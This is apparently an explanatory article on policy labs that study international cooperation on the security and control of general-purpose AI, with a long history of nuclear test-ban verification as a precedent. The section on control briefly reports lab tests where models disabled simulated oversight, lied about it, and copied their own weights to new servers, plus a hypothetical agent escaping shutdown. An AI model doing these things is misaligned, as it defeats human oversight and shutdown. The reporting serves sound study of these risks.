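# Policy Labs and International Cooperation on the Security and Control of General-Purpose AI

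## What policy labs for AI cooperation are

A policy lab for AI cooperation is an organisation, outside government and the companies that build AI, that studies how countries could jointly keep general-purpose AI secure and under human control, and advises policymakers. Most are small. Their staff write proposals for agreements, train officials, bring together experts from rival countries and brief ministries. One such lab, the French General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, works on "security and international coordination issues", according to its entry on the makesense job board, *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab*. Others call themselves centres, institutes or think tanks, and many organisations with "policy lab" in their names do something else.

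### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, whereas narrow AI does one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The same large language model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and translate a letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes this distinction. It classes agents, which are systems that use tools and act on the web with little human oversight, as general-purpose AI. It also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to many tasks.

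Regulators need a more precise definition. Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers on the law, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products, regardless of how its maker puts it on the market. The full wording, given on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Agents have no separate legal definition, but the European Commission takes the view in another FAQ that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them.

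A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers low.

### Security, control and loss of control

Security, as a policy term, means protecting models against theft and misuse, and protecting the public against attacks made with them. Thieves want a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Models can also help attackers find flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals can use such findings to break into the software, though its owner can also use them to repair it.

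Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. So far, failures of control have been easiest to see in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. The researchers had lost part of their control over these models, but only within a test they could end.

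Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an agent with access to a company's cloud account could copy its own weights to rented servers in another country and keep running after the company shuts down the original. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. But the models that researchers had tested could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud providers require.

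According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that can undermine control, is inclined to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Of these conditions, governments can influence deployment most directly, because it depends on ordinary administrative choices, such as whether an agent may run code or move money, which networks it can reach, and whether it works inside a power grid or at a customer-service desk. Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. Some think the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence dates from before December 2025 and so doesn't cover the agent incidents of 2026.

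Officials do not all mean the same thing by "loss of control". Apollo Research's *Technical AI Governance* presents a November 2025 "playbook" that starts from policymakers' lack of a uniform definition and offers a taxonomy of degrees instead. European documents also use the term differently. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of human control over AI as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, refers to "loss of control over the model". Losing control over one model is a much smaller event than losing control over AI. Two governments could sign a text on "loss of control" with different events in mind, and much of what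 policy labs do is find such differences before the signing.

### Why one country's rules may not suffice

Most countries use general-purpose AI developed abroad. Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that 64.5% of notable models from 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Governments elsewhere can regulate how their hospitals and banks use these models, but they have little control over how developers train them. A fault in one widely used model can affect many sectors and countries at once. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, no authority can recall them.

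Chips raise a similar difficulty, because a customer can use them from another country without owning them. *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, the home page of a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), features research on the security risks of remote access to advanced American computing power through the cloud. An export rule that covers only the physical chip does not restrict this access. Attacks can also cross borders, with the attacker in one jurisdiction, the model's developer in another and the victim in a third. Firms can move to wherever the rules are laxest.

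Governments also fear falling behind. If a government orders longer safety testing before release and its rival does not, it delays its own companies, gives up part of its lead, and still faces the risk from the rival's models. Both governments may prefer mutual restraint, where neither gains on the other, to a race, yet still refuse to go first. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off between domestic capability and safety measures, and note that it sharpens when a country believes others are not taking comparable steps. A promise alone does little to change that belief, so some policy labs are interested in verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement does what it promised.

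More international coordination is not necessarily better. It limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for countries to try different rules, and can take years to negotiate, while the capabilities of leading systems change from month to month. Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the record of a session at the Internet Governance Forum, includes a sharper objection from Joanna Bryson, who argued that a single governance structure would probably get captured and that many who push for uniformity come from the country that already holds much of the power. Anne Flanagan, a former EU policymaker, called instead for interoperability, meaning different rules that work together. These objections apply most strongly to a common rulebook. A narrow agreement, such as one to warn other countries when someone steals a model, would leave most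 domestic law alone, though Bryson's concern about who drafts the rules would remain.

### Policy labs and their neighbours

People most often confuse policy labs with AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Some of these institutes now have "security" in their names. In 2026, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) published a call by its head, Antonio Krüger, for a German institute that would monitor the development of AI and continuously advise the federal government. A policy lab also gives advice, but it has no government authority, and a ministry can ignore it without consequences.

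An AI developer designs, builds or adapts AI, and knows things that outsiders do not, such as what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. Policy labs often have to work from what developers choose to disclose. Developers also have products to sell, so they have more to gain from lenient rules than policy labs do.

The line between policy labs and model evaluators, which test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, is thin. Apollo Research is a model evaluator that also helps governments and international organisations draw up rules. In December 2025 it issued a memorandum on how the EU's AI Act treats models that companies run in-house, and in March 2026 it made a submission to NIST, the American standards agency, on the security of AI agents. Both are policy-lab work. Since an organisation can belong to two types, it is more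 useful to ask what a given team was doing on a given occasion than to classify the whole organisation.

Campaign groups seek support for an outcome they have already chosen. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, sent recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan that included protecting the presidency from "AI loss-of-control". The institute also publishes research, and policy labs have convictions of their own, so the difference between the two is one of emphasis.

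A university department's purpose is to teach and to add to its discipline, whether or not policymakers use its research, but it can house a policy lab. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University is part of the Department of Political Science and gives students leading roles in research that it wants policymakers to use. It specialises in domestic issues such as education and criminal justice, and it says many other prominent centres focus on technical research or international competition.

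"Policy lab" also has an unrelated meaning in public administration, where it commonly refers to a unit, often inside a ministry, that helps officials design public services, for example by testing a benefits form on the people who will have to fill it in. University policy labs add to the confusion because they have little in common beyond the name.

At Cambridge, ai@cam's *Policy Lab* is a forum where researchers and policymakers meet. It has produced a brief on how far the United Kingdom can develop and govern AI according to its own priorities, and held public workshops in Liverpool and Cambridge on AI in policing, education, energy and health. The *AI Policy Lab* at Georgetown's Tech & Public Policy program took one subject at a time with an outside partner, starting with election security, then finance, then open-source AI in April 2025. The program is now redesigning the lab.

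The lab at Umeå University in Sweden is the most international of these. It set up a Global AI Policy Research Network with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, with fellowships, staff exchanges and a shared research roadmap. The roadmap's priorities include governance across borders, but its principles also cover planetary welfare and equitable growth, so its scope is much wider than security and control. At the session that Digital Watch recorded, Petter Eriksson of the Umeå lab suggested that AI researchers take inspiration from the academics who worked on nuclear proliferation in the 1950s and 1960s.

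### What the labs do

Whatever they call themselves, organisations that work on AI cooperation do research, convene meetings, train, advise and monitor. Think tanks such as IAPS do research to inform decisions that officials have to take. Meetings can be as modest as a seminar. *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI* came out of a two-day meeting in California in September 2024. The American and French committees of the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) brought together experts, companies and policymakers there under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. PECC suggests policy priorities to officials of APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies.

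Training takes longer to have an effect. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs fellowships and says former participants work in government, at the developers DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at other think tanks.

| Kind of work | Product | Usual audience | One organisation that does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Policy papers and proposals | Officials, legislators, industry leaders | IAPS |
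| Convening | Seminars, joint recommendations | Experts and officials from several countries | PECC |
| Training | Fellowships and courses | People heading for posts in government, companies or think tanks | GovAI |
| Advising | Briefings, memoranda, responses to consultations | Ministries and agencies | Georgetown's Tech & Public Policy program |
| Monitoring | Ratings and trackers | The public, the press, officials, the companies under review | Future of Life Institute |

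The monitoring entry refers to the AI Safety Index. In its summer 2026 edition, seven experts assess the safety practices of nine companies. Projects often fall under more than one heading. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a product of both research and convening, because experts wrote it jointly. It has a separate section on loss-of-control risk assessment, which at least puts the subject on a list that contributors worked out together.

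### Judging a lab's influence

*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, treats the "pathways to influence" on key actors as a separate line of study. A workable way to judge how much a policy lab affects what governments do is to check whether the lab produced something, officials used it, a decision reflected it, and conduct changed.

Each step needs its own evidence. A publication proves that the lab produced something. Evidence of use can be a citation in an official document, an official's own account, or a memo that borrows the lab's argument. To show an effect on a decision, an evaluator has to compare texts, ideally successive drafts, and see whether the wording moved towards the lab's proposal after the lab made it. A change in conduct is the hardest to show, because a government or company has to behave differently from before, not just announce that it will.

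Georgetown's election work shows how hard it can be to trace a program's effect on policy. The program convened election-security experts and senior policymakers, wrote recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security, its cybersecurity agency, the Justice Department and the FBI, and then briefed the agencies. The briefings show that officials heard the recommendations, but not that they used them, and the program's account names no agency decision that followed. The program does report another result, a lasting coalition on election security.

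GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* goes further, claiming that the first international report on AI risks, the EU's code of practice and leading companies' voluntary frameworks all drew on its researchers' output and expertise. This may well be right, but GovAI has the most reason to claim it, and a reader cannot tell from the claim which passages would have been different without GovAI.

A policy lab's influence is hard to trace because governments take advice from many sources. In the 2026 edition of the international report, Bengio and colleagues thank about thirty civil-society organisations and eighteen companies as reviewers, as well as the advisory panel, the senior advisers and dozens of informal readers. GovAI is among the reviewers and one of its researchers is among the writers, and people from several other policy labs also appear. If a sentence in the report matches a lab's earlier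 paper, the lab may have supplied it, or many others in the field may already have held the same view. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so tracing a sentence to a lab would not by itself show that the lab influenced government policy.

Much advice also leaves no public record. Officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them, which is the point of the Chatham House Rule, and a lab that advertised its private briefings might not be invited to give another. *Advanced AI governance* estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, in part because a significant portion of the key work is unpublished. Some labs have surely had more effect than anyone can show, but the lack of a public record also makes it hard to identify those that had none.

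In a hypothetical case, a lab publishes a paper proposing that two governments warn each other within 72 hours when someone steals the weights of a frontier model. An official in one foreign ministry reads it, invites the authors to brief her and copies the 72-hour clause into her memo for upcoming talks. The lab has produced something, and an official has used it. At the talks, the other side rejects any deadline, and in the joint statement both governments promise only to "exchange views on AI security", a phrase they had both used the year before. No decision reflects the proposal. Eight months later, thieves copy a model's weights and neither government warns the other, so conduct has not changed either, though the lab can truthfully write that a foreign ministry drew on its work.

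If the joint statement had included the 72-hour deadline, the decision would have matched the paper. But the ministry's own cybersecurity staff might have asked for the same deadline, based on rules on data breaches. The memo could show whose idea it was, though the ministry keeps its memos confidential.

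## From arms-control science to the first AI governance centres, 1957 to 2022

Policy labs for AI cooperation took much of their method from nuclear arms control, where scientists from rival countries began to meet in the 1950s. The results of expert advice are also easier to check in that older field, because governments have since released many of the once-confidential panel reports and negotiating positions.

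### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1957, scientists from East and West spent six days in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, discussing the danger of nuclear weapons. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, 22 scientists attended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat led the effort. They had planned to hold the meeting in India, but the Suez crisis prevented this, and Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railroad magnate, offered to pay for travel and board if they met in Pugwash, his home town.

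Many more conferences followed. Pugwash is an early example of Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries speak as individuals and not for their governments. A Soviet physicist could try out an idea there without committing Moscow to it, but for the same reason no participant could make promises on a government's behalf. Some scientists stayed away because they did not think it was their place to take a political stand.

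Pugwash claims to have contributed to several treaties. A history of the movement on the Nobel Prize's website, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits it with "useful background roles" in preparing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. This modest claim is hard to check because the history does not link any meeting to any clause. One Pugwash proposal, made during a long argument over whether seismologists could police a nuclear test ban, is easier to trace.

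### The Geneva experts and the test ban, 1958 to 1963

Fallout drove the demand for a ban on nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before setting up monitoring, but the United States feared secret Soviet tests and wanted monitoring first. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the attempts to negotiate a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), describes how President Eisenhower proposed in April 1958 that technical experts study the problem, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow automatically, whereas the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet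 delegation therefore included a high-ranking diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers to accompany the American physicists.

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Unlike the Pugwash participants, its members were government delegates. They soon agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal a test in the atmosphere, and that sound waves would reveal one in the ocean. A deep underground test releases no debris, so only seismic waves reveal it, and earthquakes also produce seismic waves. The experts had data from a single underground nuclear explosion, the American RAINIER test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the force of 1,700 tons of TNT). About ten earthquakes of comparable seismic strength occur every day.

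The experts relied on "first motion" to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so when its fastest wave, the P-wave, reaches a distant station, the ground there should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground should first move down at some stations. But at most stations, someone could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires, so the Western delegates would not rely on stations that the suspected country ran by itself.

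The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the system had to catch, and the delegations proposed very different networks:

| Proposal | Control posts | Basis or expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Spacing suited to hearing atmospheric tests; existing earthquake stations would cover underground ones |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
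| British | 160 to 170, plus 10 ships | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

The conference recommended a system based on the British plan. A newspaper report, the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, gives the distance between posts as 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts also expected the system to locate five-kiloton events to within about five miles. Inspectors would have to check the remaining 10% on the ground. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and American experts about 100. The conference left open which unexplained events would lead to an inspection. The West wanted all of them inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

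Governments acted on the report at once. On 22 August, a day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. The three nuclear powers rushed through large test series in the two months before the talks, then stopped for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. By the four steps of influence, this is a strong case because the experts wrote a report, leaders used it to open negotiations, and testing stopped for a while. Still, Moscow had announced in March, before the experts met, that it would stop testing if the others did.

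The technical agreement did not last. Underground tests in Nevada in October 1958 suggested that the Geneva system would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, though by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true figure was about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the American military, calculated that a bomb set off in a big enough cavity might produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Soviet delegates were outraged that a country supposedly serious about a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat on it.

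Politics also shaped what Washington asked its experts. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* records that the panel met in January 1959 to look for ways of improving the Geneva system without adding manned control posts. The panel instead recommended increasing the number of seismometers at each post from 10 to 100. It also called for raising annual funding for seismology from about $0.7 million to about $18 million, and the government provided the money. Some of it paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose data later helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

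At the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested monitoring countries from inside with sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes". After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Soviet government made this unofficial proposal part of its negotiating position, proposed three sites and said foreigners could help install the equipment. But Moscow wanted the boxes to replace on-site inspections, while Washington wanted both. Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. American officials thought seven boxes might be enough, but the Soviet side would accept only three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without agreement.

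That July, the two governments and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. The negotiations took ten days, and the text does not mention verification, because each country could monitor the others from outside. Nobody built the Geneva network, and the nuclear powers set off more than 1,500 underground explosions over the next thirty years. Richards and Zavales argue that the belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a comprehensive ban, and that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963. Better science might not have been enough in 1963, because Kennedy lacked the Senate votes for a comprehensive ban and Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. When governments agreed on a comprehensive ban in 1996, its monitoring system had 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had recommended in 1958.

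### Three stations in Kazakhstan

A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The accusation depended on how they converted the size of a seismic signal into the size of a bomb. In 1981 seismologists reported this relation for the Nevada test site, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

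*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

For the main Soviet test area, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, they later arrived at a different one:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to a yield of about 470 kilotons, which would look like a gross violation. The formulas differ largely because the rock deep under Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada does.

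In the mid-1980s this correction was still controversial. Western scientists had little data from nearby and needed instruments inside the Soviet Union. According to a grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, regional measurements had come only from stations in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed geologically active regions on the way.

They got them through a private agreement that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, signed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow on 28 May 1986. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), name the signatories as Adrian DeWind for the NRDC and Yevgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice president. The Soviet Union was then observing a testing moratorium it had declared the year before, and wanted the United States to join.

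On 9 July a team from three American universities set up the first station, which the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. The three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, were roughly 200 kilometres from the test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), the project's own account, describes how the team first used portable instruments to measure background noise and choose the sites. Workers then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into granite, where the ground is quieter, for more sensitive equipment. The scientists wanted to know how noisy the ground was at each frequency, how much a borehole helped, and how fast and how far seismic waves travelled through the region. On 21 July the Karkaralinsk station recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away,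 with a clear signal up to at least 30 hertz. Such high frequencies fade over long distances, so being able to record them was one of the main benefits of being close.

Soviet staff would live at the Kazakh stations while visiting Americans worked from a headquarters at Karkaralinsk. To make the arrangement reciprocal, the partners chose three matching locations around the Nevada test site, one in California and two in Nevada. American foundations paid most of the American costs.

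In 1963 the US government, looking for a way to police a treaty, had refused three stations as too few. The NRDC could accept three because it only needed to gather data and show that such stations were possible. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC scientist, told reporters he hoped the project would prove that they were.

In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured an explosion at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the treaty of 1974 came into force with a new protocol on verification. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the project helped restart the stalled talks by showing that the allegations of Soviet violations were mistaken. Gorbachev, however, had wanted a test ban before any American seismologist arrived. The last test at Semipalatinsk took place in late 1989, after mass protests in Kazakhstan. President Nazarbayev closed the site on 29 August 1991, according to a history of the site by NTI,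 an American nuclear security organisation. It is reasonable to credit the scientists with removing a technical objection and showing both governments that they could tolerate foreign instruments on their soil, but the decision to stop testing had other causes too.

### How experts reach governments

Political scientists have tried to explain when experts matter in cases like these. The best-known account is Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a journal issue on knowledge and international policy. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to policy-relevant knowledge. The community's members share certain values, agree on what causes the problem, use the same tests for whether a claim is valid, and pursue a common policy project. They need not be natural scientists or meet regularly.

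The process begins when leaders do not understand how a problem works. They may not know what is in their country's interest, let alone how other countries' choices will affect it. A crisis often makes this obvious, and they turn to specialists, who explain what causes what, which policies would fail and who would gain or lose. If the specialists agree, their explanation narrows the options that officials consider. Some specialists then take posts in ministries or international secretariats, where they can keep applying it after the crisis has passed. If experts in several countries share the explanation, their governments' policies can converge.

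Adler (1992) applied this account to nuclear arms control in *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same issue. The community he described consisted of American strategists, economists and physicists who had worked at places such as RAND and in wartime laboratories. They faced extreme uncertainty, because nobody had fought a nuclear war and leaders had only theories to go by. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer in this community, recalled serving in 1957 as staff director of a government study on defence against nuclear attack. The study convinced him that protecting the American population was not really feasible, however great the effort, because the Soviet Union would match it. On this view, missile defences could make both countries less safe, since each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences.

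The community gained access to government through the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up in 1957. Its members included Wiesner and Hans Bethe, who led the first American panel on monitoring a test ban. The American government later based its negotiations with Moscow on the community's ideas. Soviet experts and officials gradually came to share them, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. Adler stresses that the ideas spread from one country and that the community was a collection of factions with common opponents. A group can therefore have influence without agreeing on everything, though it helps to agree on the point a treaty is about.

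### Do leaders hear only what suits them?

A sceptic could read the same history as evidence that experts disagree and leaders pick the ones who support what they already want to do. Eisenhower could listen to Bethe, who thought a test ban would benefit the United States, or to Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who compared policing a ban to chasing bootleggers. Moscow adopted the black boxes when they offered a way to avoid inspections. The treaty that governments signed in 1963 left out everything the experts had found difficult.

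Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong, and that studies of American policy had found only slight and passing influence by scientists. He replies that a leader who does not know which policy serves his interests cannot simply choose the advice that suits him, and that experts brought in for political reasons may end up steering policy towards goals the leader did not have in mind. Haas also accepts that the distribution of power between countries still limits how far agreement among experts can influence policy. One article in his collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could decide matters only in areas removed from everyday politics.

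The seismic case partly supports both sides. Technical findings did change positions. New data led the American government to withdraw its confidence in the Geneva system in 1959, and in August 1962 better data made it willing to accept fewer inspections. Neither change produced a comprehensive treaty. Some of the most influential findings, such as Romney's estimate of Soviet earthquakes, were also wrong. Haas's theory allows for this because it concerns whether experts are influential, not whether they are right, but such errors are a reason for caution about treating influence as a measure of success.

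Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied contacts between Soviet and Western arms-control experts, found that the structure of the state strongly influenced when Soviet leaders listened to them. Outsiders had few ways into the centralised Soviet system, but a scientist the leader listened to could get an idea carried out, because few people lower down could block it. Velikhov was in this position under Gorbachev. As the system opened up in the late 1980s and then collapsed, foreign and domestic experts could get a hearing more easily, but their opponents could now organise too, which made it harder to get results. A leader still had to be receptive, so Evangelista's evidence doesn't refute the sceptic, but it does explain why similar advice can succeed under one leader and fail under another.

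Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most research on epistemic communities has looked at groups of scientists, often one case at a time. Researchers who choose a single case are likely to choose one where the experts influenced policy. The many expert groups that governments ignored are harder to find, so nobody knows how often the process Haas describes fails.

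### The first AI governance centres

When researchers began to study the governance of advanced AI in the 2010s, some went back to this literature. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, recommended Adler's article, *The emergence of cooperation*, and used the same title. The post described the arms-control community as similar to the movement in many ways. A commenter had already used Adler's work to draw lessons for military AI. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists historical case studies among the field's methods, including studies of failed attempts to govern earlier technologies.

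The Oxford group developed within the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. The political scientist Allan Dafoe led its work on AI governance, and in 2018 he published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which divides the field into three parts. The first, on the technical landscape, covers what AI may become able to do, how soon, and what inputs it will need. The second, on AI politics, covers how companies, publics and governments will behave, including whether countries will race each other and what agreements they could verify. The third, on ideal governance, covers what institutions people would want if they could cooperate. Dafoe's questions about races and verification come almost directly from arms control. In 2021 he and the historian Waqar Zaidi published a study of the Baruch Plan, the American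 proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

The group became GovAI, which left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Its host, the Future of Humanity Institute, belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Outside the university, GovAI could recruit and raise money for itself. The institute closed in April 2024 after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. GovAI was still publishing in 2026. Among its posts from 2021 and 2022, one discusses why agents that would gain from cooperating often fail to do so, another deals with the dilemma developers face in deciding how to share large models, and a third argues that a planned American research facility should give academics controlled access to models as well as data.

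Cambridge had two centres, and both stayed in the university. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. It studies threats that could end or permanently damage civilisation, including AI, engineered diseases and environmental collapse. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with a large grant from the Leverhulme Trust and partners from Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It covers a broader range of AI questions, from the nature of intelligence to bias and the portrayal of machines in fiction. Neither centre was set up mainly to advise foreign ministries, and their researchers worked to academic standards and largely on academic timetables.

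Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was much closer to government from the start. Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, founded it in 2019 within the university's School of Foreign Service. CSET studied what gives a country an advantage in AI, such as chips, data and skilled workers, and translated Chinese policy documents for readers in Washington. A school that trains diplomats suited this work better than a philosophy faculty would have, and CSET remained there after Matheny left for a White House post in 2021. His move is an example of the access that Haas and Adler describe, although one appointment does not show which of a centre's ideas a government adopted.

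A university gives a new centre credibility and a supply of students, but the centre must follow the university's rules on hiring, contracts and money. These rules suit writing books better than answering a consultation in three weeks. The Oxford case shows how serious conflicts over such rules can become, while the Cambridge centres and CSET show that a centre could stay within its university. All of these centres also depended on a small number of private donors.

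These centres probably did not form an epistemic community by Haas's definition. Their researchers shared a policy project and many values, but experts disagreed, as they still do, about whether advanced AI could escape human control and what would cause it to. Haas classes groups that share values without agreeing on causes as interest groups or social movements. He adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. The early AI centres could rarely be tested in this way because there was little evidence about systems that did not yet exist.

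### Where the arms-control model fits badly

The AI governance centres took from arms control the habit of doing technical groundwork before governments negotiate, an interest in thresholds and verification, and the practice of moving people between research and public office. Informal meetings between Chinese and Western experts later followed the example of the Pugwash conferences. Other parts of the arms-control model are harder to apply to AI.

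Governments built nuclear weapons, so they could stop testing by giving an order. During the pause that began in 1958, American officials did not even let the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. Private companies, however, build most frontier AI models, so a government that promises restraint has to impose it on firms with investors, customers and lawyers. The most knowledgeable experts often work for those firms, whereas in 1958 both delegations in Geneva could consult scientists who had access to their own side's test results.

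Nuclear explosions also have few civilian uses, but even those caused trouble. Washington planned to use nuclear devices in seismic research and engineering, and in 1961 the Kennedy administration said it would ask Congress to let Soviet experts look inside them. Most uses of general-purpose AI, by contrast, are civilian, and opening every commercial model to foreign inspectors would expose trade secrets on a scale no government has accepted. Limits on AI could also delay a medical tool or raise the price of a service, whereas a nuclear test ban took away nothing the public used.

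The hardest difference to overcome is in detection. An underground nuclear explosion sends a seismic wave through the whole Earth that no government can prevent, though experts still spent years arguing over how to distinguish it from an earthquake. Training a model makes no comparable signal. It uses electricity and produces heat, but so does every other job in a data centre, and a thief who copies a finished model may leave no physical trace. Some researchers hope that inspectors might be able to measure computation instead, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. Seismologists also had decades to improve their methods, since the energy released by a one-kiloton explosion stayed the same. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a threshold that catches dangerous models one year may miss them the next.

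## Proposed institutions, AI summits and the shared scientific report, 2023 to 2026

By the summer of 2023, the UN Secretary-General, the BRICS countries and several leading AI companies had called for international cooperation on AI, and Britain was preparing the first global summit on AI safety. Hardly anyone had said what a new institution would do or which countries would have to join it. Policy researchers began to work on these questions, mostly by borrowing from existing organisations.

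*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies. A scientific commission would assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would spread access to advanced AI, and a fourth would carry out joint safety research. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that these bodies might one day regulate. The DeepMind authors included Allan Dafoe, who had led the Oxford group that became GovAI.

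### A scientific panel

The model for the commission was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. A panel like this is the easiest of the designs to agree on, because members have to nominate experts and share the cost but don't have to accept limits on what they build.

The analogy with climate science is weakest on the evidence. The IPCC could draw on decades of published measurements, whereas research on advanced AI was thin in 2023 and companies held much of the data. IPCC assessments take years, and an AI report produced that slowly would describe models that developers had already replaced. Ho and colleagues also expected attempts to politicise the proposed AI panel.

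### An inspection agency

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would inspect developers and data centres and report violations, perhaps to the UN Security Council.

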